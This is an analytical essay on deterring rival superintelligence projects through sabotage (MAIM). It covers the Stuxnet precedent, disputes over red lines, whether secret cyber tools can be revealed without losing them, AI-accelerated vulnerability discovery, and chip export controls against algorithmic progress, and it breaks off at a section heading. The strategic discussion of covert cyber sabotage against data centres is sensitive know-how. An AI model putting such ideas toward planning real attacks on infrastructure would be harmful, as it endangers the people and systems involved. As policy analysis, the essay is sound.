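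Abecassis's main precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that apparently damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 or early 2010. He writes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. That agrees with the original estimate by Albright, Brannan and Walrond in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). They calculated from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The most Iran had ever installed there was 8,692, so this is between 11 and 12 percent. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports a later estimate from the same team of about 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11 percent.

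The original estimate was more tentative than Abecassis's use of it suggests. The 11 percent is a share of all the centrifuges at the plant, and nobody outside knew how many of those Stuxnet could reach. In the worst-hit section, 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges (61 percent) went out of service. Albright and colleagues also could not rule out badly made parts as the cause of the failures. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges could break in an ordinary year, so the plant lost about as many in a few months as it might normally lose in a year.

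Iran recovered quickly in some respects. Its output of enriched uranium rose during those months, although it remained far below what the centrifuges should have produced. Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but that it may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to do limited damage and stay hidden.

Stuxnet is good evidence that a state can slow a well-guarded project without stopping it. It is weaker evidence of how much sabotage could achieve, because its makers may have held back to avoid discovery. Natanz was also unusually easy to repair, since its designers expected centrifuges to break and made them quick to replace. Advanced AI chips might take much longer to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years, and that the largest data centres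 give off too much heat to be easily moved underground.

Mazarr disagrees about how many targets there are. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both views could be right, because crippling a whole AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, whereas stopping a recursion that needs one of a few enormous data centres could take far fewer.

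Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halt AI development in any scenario, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. The exercises are better evidence of what states might try than of how well it would work, because someone has to decide in advance how much damage an imaginary attack does.

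### What a delay is worth

Repeated delays can add up to denial. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work, and every four months an attack wipes out two months' progress. The project then takes 20 months. If each attack wipes out four months' progress, it never finishes. Whether sabotage delays a project or stops it therefore depends on how much work each attack destroys and how often the attacker can repeat it. Saved copies of a model reduce the loss from each attack on a training run, but they don't help if an attack destroys the chips.

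Even a single delay could matter between close competitors. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage delayed the American project by six months, China could catch up, provided its own work continued undisturbed. But if the United States retaliated and delayed China by six months as well, the gap would be the same as before and both countries would reach superintelligence later. The exercises that Abecassis describes settled into roughly this pattern.

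A country that can't catch up gains less from delaying a rival's project. Russia, with its weak AI industry, could delay an American project by a year and still be just as far from having one of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

The value of a delay to Russia, and to any government that fears an accident more than defeat, depends on what happens during it. In the peaceful outcome that Delaney describes, China begins with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which leaves time for talks. It then offers to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Each country would need a way to verify the other's compliance. Otherwise each would have a reason to secretly restart before the other, and the delay would only postpone the race.

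Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that researchers could also use the time to work on making AI systems safe, and governments could use it to prepare for their effects. But they don't expect deterrence to halt progress permanently, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving and might eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a new AI capability tends to fall after one developer demonstrates it, which gives more and more actors reason to acquire it. If the steps toward superintelligence also become cheaper, a state that relies on sabotage will have to watch a growing number of projects.

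Delaney counts MAIM as a success if it delays American AI by at least six months and the United States backs down. He puts the chance of this at about 25 percent, which he gets by multiplying three estimates:

- A 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- A 60 percent chance that, if so, China causes a delay of at least six months.
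- A 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China's sabotage causes the delay but deterrence fails because the United States refuses to back down. These estimates are one analyst's guesses.

### The dispute over red lines

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The first problem is the lack of a clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Progress may also be hard to see, because developers could hide their data centres or spread the work across several sites. Even if outsiders can see a project, they may struggle to judge how dangerous its AI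 is.

Rehman and colleagues expect this uncertainty to make a standoff dangerous, and they call the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Each country would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing when the critical moment had come.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They argue that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis worries that a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. If those projections are too optimistic, inspections could help states agree on earlier red lines.

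They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They think a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague, but that continuing talks could make a rough line clearer. If talks failed, a first act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

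The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone would know if the grid went down, even if a rival didn't know how much damage would provoke the United States. With AI, the threatening state may not know where the threshold for sabotage is or whether its rival has crossed it. A vague threshold can make a cautious rival stay well short of it. But if a crossing is hard to detect, a bold rival can go ahead unnoticed, or a frightened government can attack a harmless project.

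Recent developments give the salami-slicing objection some support. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably already visible. Full automation may be the last of many small steps, in which case a foreign intelligence service would have to find out how much human researchers still contributed.

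Inspections could answer that question, but Abecassis thinks the argument for them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the threat is believable only if a state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, which may itself require inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the dangerous project, such as ordinary AI businesses or assets unrelated to AI. That would be punishment, and other states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail. Espionage would be a less drastic solution if it revealed enough to support a first demand for inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would, because security at most AI laboratories was remarkably lax when they wrote in September 2025.

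Mazarr has since questioned whether there will be a critical moment at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, without giving any country absolute dominance. That would make the trigger harder to identify, but also make sabotage less necessary. Deterrence by sabotage works best if AI improves fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slowly enough for others to notice and respond. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably meet both conditions.

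### Whether a rival would believe the threat

A state might see a dash coming and still not dare to interfere. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is a normal, legitimate activity today, while firing missiles at data centres is not. China might also decide to risk American domination rather than retaliation that could turn nuclear. If American leaders expect China to think this way, they have little reason to take its threat of sabotage seriously.

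Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that a state could escape the threat by moving quickly, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals acted, it might be able to block their attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that norms will change as governments understand what is at stake, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND paper's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive," arguing that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. To show that states would be willing to carry out sabotage, they note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. This is a good argument that states would use the lower rungs of the ladder, but it doesn't show that a president would order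 a missile strike on a foreign company's data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important answer is that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas MAD relies on retaliation. To retaliate, a country needs weapons that survive a first attack and leaders who know who attacked, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could count on either with AI. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable either, because a project that will probably fail is a poor investment regardless of who makes it fail.

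This answer is convincing for deterrence by denial. Preemption even has an advantage over punishment, because a state that acts in time can still save itself, while punishing a rival that has already won may achieve nothing.

The answer works less well for the rest of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use increasingly severe sabotage to show how worried they are and how much further they would go. Hidden sabotage can still make a project fail, but a government that doesn't know who damaged its data centre, or thinks the damage was an accident, can't tell whose demands it is supposed to meet.

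Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, frightened states with poor information might attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply if governments are already inclined toward sabotage. If they are not, teaching them to see a rival's AI research as an imminent threat could create some of the danger MAIM is supposed to contain.

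### If covert means stop working

The case that MAIM is safer than open confrontation depends largely on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, covert sabotage and cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if these methods stopped working. Governments would probably guard a large, state-backed AI project much better than companies guard their laboratories today. The project could also use its own AI systems to find and fix software flaws, and better surveillance could expose intruders. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks might then do little damage, and a state that still wanted to stop the project could only use military strikes.

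Without the middle steps of the escalation ladder, a state could no longer begin with a minor disruption and wait for a response, so its first serious warning might be a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a country that mistakenly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The country might fire on the building to keep its threat believable, and risk a nuclear war by doing so.

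A country could run out of mild options for sabotage even if cyberattacks were still possible, because they might do too little damage or work only for some countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. A country without such forces could run out of mild options long before the United States or China did.

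Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against heavy protection is partly an answer to this problem. Delaney similarly suggests that supporters of MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can still see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a laboratory that a foreign government can sabotage is also easier for criminals and other states to steal from. That conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

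Despite this danger, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. An unrestrained race would also make nuclear war more likely, and they can't say which risk is greater. They think deterrence deserves most consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close and there are few other ways to prevent it.

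## Threatening with sabotage tools that must stay secret

Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than the higher rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, but it is harder to use as a threat. The rival has to believe that the state can get into its systems. The most convincing proof is to show how, but that would let the rival's engineers fix the vulnerability.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) point out that what they call a clandestine capability may stop working altogether once an enemy learns about it, while most weapons, such as a new tank or missile, still work. Their example is an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the United States meant to exploit, it could fix them.

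Many sabotage tools depend on zero-days, which are flaws in software that its maker doesn't yet know about. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, note that a zero-day can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders had a patch within weeks of discovering it. A state that threatens a cyberattack in enough detail to convince the target therefore also gives the target enough to defend itself, but with less detail the target can't tell the threat from a bluff.

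### When to conceal and when to reveal

Most earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is often wrong in a long peacetime rivalry, when a state may gain more from impressing its rival than it loses in a war that may never come. They find that two things help decide whether a state reveals a capability:

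- *How unique it is.* A state that could duplicate the capability, or get the same effect another way, loses little by exposing it.
- *How the rival is likely to respond.* If countermeasures would be slow, expensive or unpopular with the rival's own armed forces, the capability stays useful after the rival learns of it.

Their earlier essay describes a case at each extreme. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a secret programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control, including that of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and lied about it, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air defence communications to expose the lie. This disclosure was less risky because other sources could provide similar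 intelligence and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a costly overhaul of their procedures.

The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking them but kept this secret, since the Soviets might respond by making their submarines quieter. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, the advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s, after John Walker's spy ring told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. The United States needed years to recover part of that advantage.

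The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from official American statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Moscow could learn from these statements that its submarines were in danger without learning how the Americans found them.

By Green and Long's test, a state should usually keep secret any software flaw it finds in a rival's AI project. A leading laboratory's skilled engineers can change its software in days, whereas quieter submarines take years to build. The state has more reason to reveal that it could disable power equipment that would take a year to replace. A dash also favours secrecy, because a state that may need its tool within months has little time to benefit from a reputation or develop a replacement.

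### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Gartzke and Lindsay start from the theory that wars can break out because the two sides expect different results. If both knew how a war would end, they could usually find a settlement they both preferred to fighting. Nuclear weapons make agreement easier because states can display them without making them much less effective. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites observe its bases.

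A secret intrusion into nuclear command and control removes this shared understanding. The attacker knows that the other side may be unable to launch its missiles, but can't mention it without losing the advantage. The target still believes in its missiles and stands firm. Each side then has reason to expect the other to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay set out how a nuclear crisis might develop depending on what the target detects:

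| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Stable deterrence | War |
| Target detects an intrusion it can't fix | Attacker can bluff | Attacker can coerce |
| Target believes it has found and fixed an intrusion | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

In the middle row, a frightened target might also use its weapons before it loses them. These outcomes are theoretical, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a later study based on wargames, noted that research had not yet shown which routes to instability were more likely.

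The same difference in beliefs can also defeat deterrence by denial for AI projects. Suppose a dash has a 60 percent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10, and a rival can secretly cut the chance of success by 90 percent, to 6 percent. The dash is then worth −4, and a state that knew this would abstain. But if the state thinks sabotage would cut its chance by only 20 percent, it expects a gain of 38 and goes ahead. If the rival proves its access, the state might close most of the gaps, so that sabotage would cut the chance by only 30 percent. The dash would then be worth 32, and the state would still go ahead.

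A sabotage tool that works only while it is secret could stop a project but not deter it, because revealing the tool to make the threat would also make it ineffective. A rival that keeps the tool secret must carry out the sabotage to stop the project, and so runs the risks of discovery and retaliation that successful deterrence would have avoided.

The threatening state may also misjudge its own tools. Sulmeyer, in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users never get to practise with it in realistic conditions. A government could believe it has a 90 percent chance of stopping a dash when its real chance is far lower, and this could lead it to threaten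 too confidently and prepare too few alternatives.

### Ways to prove a capability without losing it

Holmes argues that a state can reveal what it can do while hiding how it does it. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can also make rivals waste money on defences against something they only partly understand.

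A state that has broken into an AI laboratory could do something similar by sending its rival a confidential file from the project. The file would prove that the state had access without showing how it got in. But it would not prove that the state could damage anything, and it would alert the rival to the intrusion. The laboratory's engineers would know which computers had held the file and could start searching there. Unlike the Soviet engineers trying to counter stealth, they might need only days to find out how the intruder got in.

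A demonstration on a lesser target proves more. For example, a state could briefly shut down the cooling system at one of the rival's small commercial data centres to show that it is able and willing to cause physical disruption. But this would also give investigators a damaged system to examine, and the rival could then fix the same flaw everywhere else. Choosing a data centre that closely resembles the main one makes the demonstration more convincing but also reveals more about how to protect the main one.

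The repair can create a further risk. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates attacks from them. If the flaw is in software used by companies around the world, a public patch could help criminals attack anyone who is slow to install it, including companies in the country that carried out the demonstration.

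A state can rely on its reputation from past operations without using up any new tools. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably became somewhat better at discouraging serious cyberattacks after the world learned about Stuxnet and after Edward Snowden leaked secrets of American electronic spying. They distinguish this general deterrence from deterring a particular act in a crisis. A Chinese official who knows about Stuxnet has reason to worry about American hackers, but still doesn't know whether they can get into a particular Chinese data centre. Snowden's leaks also harmed the United States by exposing methods that had taken years to develop.

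A state with many independent tools can reveal one as proof of its capability without losing much of its ability to sabotage. Suppose it has five, each with an even chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97 percent, and if the state reveals one, the other four still give it a 94 percent chance. A state with only one tool would go from 50 percent to zero. The calculation fails if the tools share a weakness. For example, the rival might block all five at once by moving its project onto an isolated network.

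Even a state with spare tools may have little time to use them for bargaining. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that a rival can agree to terms while it is vulnerable and abandon them once it has repaired its systems. An AI developer could agree to stop training a model, spend the pause looking for intruders, and then resume training.

A general warning seems to reveal the least about a state's sabotage tools. A government might say that it can disrupt any intelligence recursion, without naming a target or a method. But a state with no tools could say the same thing, so the warning is weak evidence that the tools exist. Gartzke and Lindsay observe that the United States avoids this problem in its warnings about cyberattacks by promising to respond with any appropriate instrument of American power. Those warnings are credible largely because of forces that the United States can show openly. A state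 that issues such a warning against a dash is no longer relying on secret sabotage, and may be threatening punishment as well as denial.

Even a vague warning may now help a rival find the flaw that a sabotage tool exploits. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw when the developer knew only roughly what it was about. If a government says it can disrupt data centres through their cooling systems, the rival may use its own AI agents to search those systems for flaws.

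Secrecy inside a government makes all these methods harder to use. Green and Long describe how the United States restricts its most sensitive programmes to a few people, most of them senior and busy. Even in classified wargames, participants may have to trust that a capability exists without learning what it is, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Diplomats who don't know that a tool exists can hardly judge when to disclose it or what would be lost by doing so.

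### Whether hidden sabotage can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that sabotage can deter even when the saboteur can't be identified. This holds only if the dashing state lowers its estimate of its chance of success. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear powers must consider that someone may have compromised their systems, because such attacks are possible and attackers have good reason to hide them. But they expect the affected states to underestimate their vulnerability. If AI developers make the same mistake, the mere possibility of hidden sabotage will deter them less than it should.

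Actual failures would be stronger evidence if the developer could tell what caused them. But large engineering projects also fail for ordinary reasons, and faulty parts were one possible explanation for the broken centrifuges at Natanz.

Suppose two training runs in ten fail for ordinary reasons, and a saboteur would raise that to six in ten. Engineers who initially think sabotage is 10 percent likely should raise their estimate to 25 percent after one failure, 50 percent after two in a row, and 75 percent after three. A more cautious saboteur might raise the failure rate only to three in ten, in which case three failures in a row would bring the engineers' estimate to just 27 percent. But the cautious saboteur does much less damage, lowering a run's chance of success from 80 percent to 70 percent, while the bolder one lowers it to 40 percent. Sabotage severe enough to stop a project is therefore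 also likely to raise suspicion, unless it can pass for a single piece of bad luck.

Besides counting failures, engineers could study records of the run, repeat part of it on other machines, and look for unauthorised changes. But finding an intruder may not prove sabotage, because cyberattacks use many of the same methods as spying. Gartzke and Lindsay also point out that detection systems raise false alarms and that a rival can trigger them deliberately. A developer might blame an ordinary fault on sabotage by a state that had no access to its systems.

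A developer that blames its engineers for a failure may fix the supposed fault and try again, while one that suspects sabotage may move the project to a better-protected site. Either will give up only if it expects more failures and sees no affordable way to prevent them. Hidden sabotage therefore deters best when it is persistent and the developer is running short of money or time.

Hidden sabotage is even less useful for steering a rival developer toward safer methods, because the developer hasn't been told what to change. If its automated research system keeps breaking down, it might switch chip suppliers rather than give up the automation. It also has no assurance that a slower, safer project would be left alone.

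The saboteur could openly announce that it considers an intelligence recursion unacceptable, then secretly sabotage recursions and leave other AI research alone. The rival might notice the pattern and understand what would make the failures stop. This requires sabotage precise enough to spare permitted work, and enough incidents for a pattern to appear. Each incident also gives investigators another chance to discover how the saboteur got in, and the rival may reach superintelligence before it understands the demand.

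### How AI changes the life of a secret tool

In 2026 AI made software flaws much easier to find. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of flaws discovered by AI stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 alone found more than 500. Anthropic introduced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year, over twice the total for 2025.

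*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises the possibility that each discovery might expose a flaw an intelligence agency was saving for later. The forum post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* considers the extreme case, in which defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left. The post leaves open whether AI will make that happen, since each new generation of models might find more elaborate flaws that earlier ones missed. Counting disclosed flaws can't settle the question either, because agencies don't reveal how many of those flaws their own tools relied on.

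Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and Hendrix and Faler write that AI has been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with repairs. AI also helps attackers. Robert Joyce, a former cybersecurity chief at the US National Security Agency, says in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that the development of zero-day attacks has "gone exponential". Google found that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a remote machine, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*. A state may therefore lose individual tools sooner but replace them faster.

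This makes uniqueness, the first of Green and Long's two considerations, matter less. If a tool is easy to replace, or the rival will probably find the flaw soon anyway, the state loses less by revealing the tool and has more reason to use it early. The forum discussion *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* gives reasons why agencies might still wait. AI may not find the most valuable flaws, waiting for a better opportunity may be worth the risk of losing a flaw, and agencies that expect to get powerful AI tools may feel less urgency. Agencies that don't wait could sabotage a project before it has crossed any red line.

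Software patches can also make sabotage harder to recognise. Within about a week in November 2026, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies suffered outages, and Hendrix and Faler note that hurried patches may have caused them. When patches often break things, a developer has more reason to think that a failed training run was an accident.

The balance between finding and fixing flaws will probably differ between targets. A laboratory close to superintelligence would have some of the best AI for checking its own software and a strong reason to repair it quickly. Hospitals, banks and power companies in the same country may take much longer. Secret tools could then stop working against the AI project while still working against these other targets. A state that relied on the tools would then have to threaten punishment instead of denial, as it had planned.

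## Withholding computing power, and how better algorithms weaken the threat

Export controls are easier to use as threats than secret sabotage tools, because a government can publish the exact list of chips it will withhold and the rival can't fix the shortage with a software patch. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. But a country with few chips can gain ground by learning to use them better.

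### Denial before a dash begins

An export control slows a rival whether or not the rival plans a dash, so in Schelling's terms it is partly brute force. It also deters if Chinese leaders conclude from their chip supply that a dash would probably fail.

The United States could instead keep selling chips to China and warn that sales will stop if China begins an intelligence recursion. Unlike a standing ban, this conditional threat gives China a reason for restraint, because China keeps its supply as long as it holds back. But China has to believe the warning, and carrying it out would cost American chipmakers a large market. A cutoff would also act slowly, because China could stockpile chips beforehand and keep using them after sales stopped. Renting out computing power gives a supplier more leverage, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once.

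The earlier example of a dash, with a 60 percent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10, shows the difference. Suppose a standing ban halves the chance of success to 30 percent and costs the rival's economy 15. The rival loses the 15 whether it dashes or not, so the loss doesn't affect its choice, and dashing still beats abstaining by 20. A conditional cut-off might lower the chance of success by only a fifth, to 48 percent, because of the stockpile, but the rival would lose the 15 only if it dashed. Dashing then beats abstaining by 23 if the cut-off is certain, and by about 37 if the rival thinks it is only half likely. With these numbers, neither measure deters by itself, and the standing ban does slightly better because it needs no credibility.

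A government can't use the same chips for both denial and punishment. Once it has banned a sale, it can't threaten to cut that sale off and can only offer to lift the ban. The United States may also want to keep some sales going because chip access gives it leverage in trade disputes.

### The American controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and how readily to grant one. It scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. Four controls matter most for China:

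- *Sales to China.* Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. They presume that they will refuse anything stronger. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, and may ship to China at most half as many of each product as American customers receive.
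- *Chinese companies abroad.* Officials also presume that they will refuse chips for a Chinese company's operations in most other countries. In guidance of May 2026, BIS told exporters to keep applying for licences for such sales.
- *Rented compute.* Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That equals just over 570 of the strongest chips that China can buy case by case. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.
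- *Likely smuggling routes.* Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers that have American headquarters.

The November rule makes its own conditional threat. Data centres already providing Chinese companies with this much compute must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions," according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is compellence with a deadline, but it targets the companies that run the data centres, not Beijing.

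The same rule formally removed a 2025 requirement to license exports of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that requirement. American controls therefore mainly restrict hardware, which is only one factor in how capable a country's AI can be.

### Effective compute and a fixed threshold

Researchers combine hardware and software in a measure called effective compute:

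*effective compute* = *hardware* × *algorithmic efficiency*

Hardware here means the amount of calculation the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is how much more each calculation achieves than it did in some starting year. If a better training method reaches the same result with a third of the calculations, efficiency has tripled. The name is a little misleading, because part of the gain comes from better training data.

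Suppose a capability needs 100 units of effective compute today and export controls limit a state to 10. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the state's chips do the work of 30 units after one year and 90 after two, and reach 100 after about 2.1 years. If its hardware also doubles every year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches 100 after about 1.3 years. In general, the wait in years is the logarithm of the ratio of required to available compute, here 10, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute.

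Tripling was a common estimate in 2024, but many newer estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only about 1.6-fold. For hardware, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows how long a state with a tenth of the necessary compute would wait at each rate.

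| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait if hardware stays fixed | Wait if hardware grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold (the example above) | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 8 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 7 months | 5 months |

Chip controls cause a much longer delay if algorithms improve slowly. Stopping the growth of the state's hardware adds more than three years to the wait in the top row, but little more than a month in the bottom row.

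The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out gains from better data and from changing a model's size. MIRI tracks the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach a given level of ability, including levels that other models had already reached. A state trying to match something its rival has already built faces a similar task, so MIRI's figure may be the most relevant one for it. That figure is also among the least certain. Ho warns that such estimates often rest on a handful of models and can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year at that pace.

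Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence would need, or whether more compute would be enough. A government that withholds chips from an AI project can therefore estimate how fast better algorithms are shortening the project's path to superintelligence, but not how long that path was when the chips were withheld.

### Why shared gains can leave the leader ahead

The state in the example reaches a capability that its rival already had enough computing power to develop, and by then the rival will have advanced further. If both countries use the same improved algorithms, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap," as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts it.

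The gap can even grow while the laggard crosses one threshold after another. Suppose efficiency triples yearly for both, the laggard's hardware doubles, and the leader's hardware quadruples. The laggard still crosses the fixed threshold after 1.3 years, but by then the leader has about 24 times as much compute instead of 10 times.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of progress in compute efficiency. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every actor do more with the compute it has, so the actors with the most compute tend to discover new capabilities first.

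Some improvements help the leader more. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed. The largest change they studied was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM when training used a million billion calculations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. Judging by those two measurements, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get only about 40% of the leader's efficiency gain from the same discovery.

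Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such progress has favoured developers with large computing resources. But their experiments were far smaller than real training runs, and Ho points out that the estimate for large models extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. AI also improved in the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily. It isn't clear whether better data also helps large developers most.

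Whether a shared gain defeats the purpose of withholding chips depends on what the threatening state fears. A state that fears a rival's decisive advantage mainly needs to stay ahead, so controls can keep working even while the rival's AI improves rapidly. But if it fears that anyone might lose control of a superintelligence, it has to keep the rival below a fixed threshold, and controls only postpone the danger.

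BIS designed its January rule to address the first fear. The rule's stated aim is to preserve American technological superiority, and it limits shipments to China to a share of American purchases. If American customers buy twice as many H200s, China may buy twice as many too. The limit does not stop China from eventually accumulating enough chips for any particular capability.

When a leader slows down, its relative lead turns back into a fixed threshold that the laggard can reach. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore argues that Americans who want to slow down for safety should ask how large the gap would be if they did. It divides China's AI capabilities into those based on its own chips, researchers and data and those derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and training on the outputs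 of American models. A pause would leave China with less new American AI to learn from, but it would not slow the progress China makes with its own resources.

### What falling costs do to enforcement

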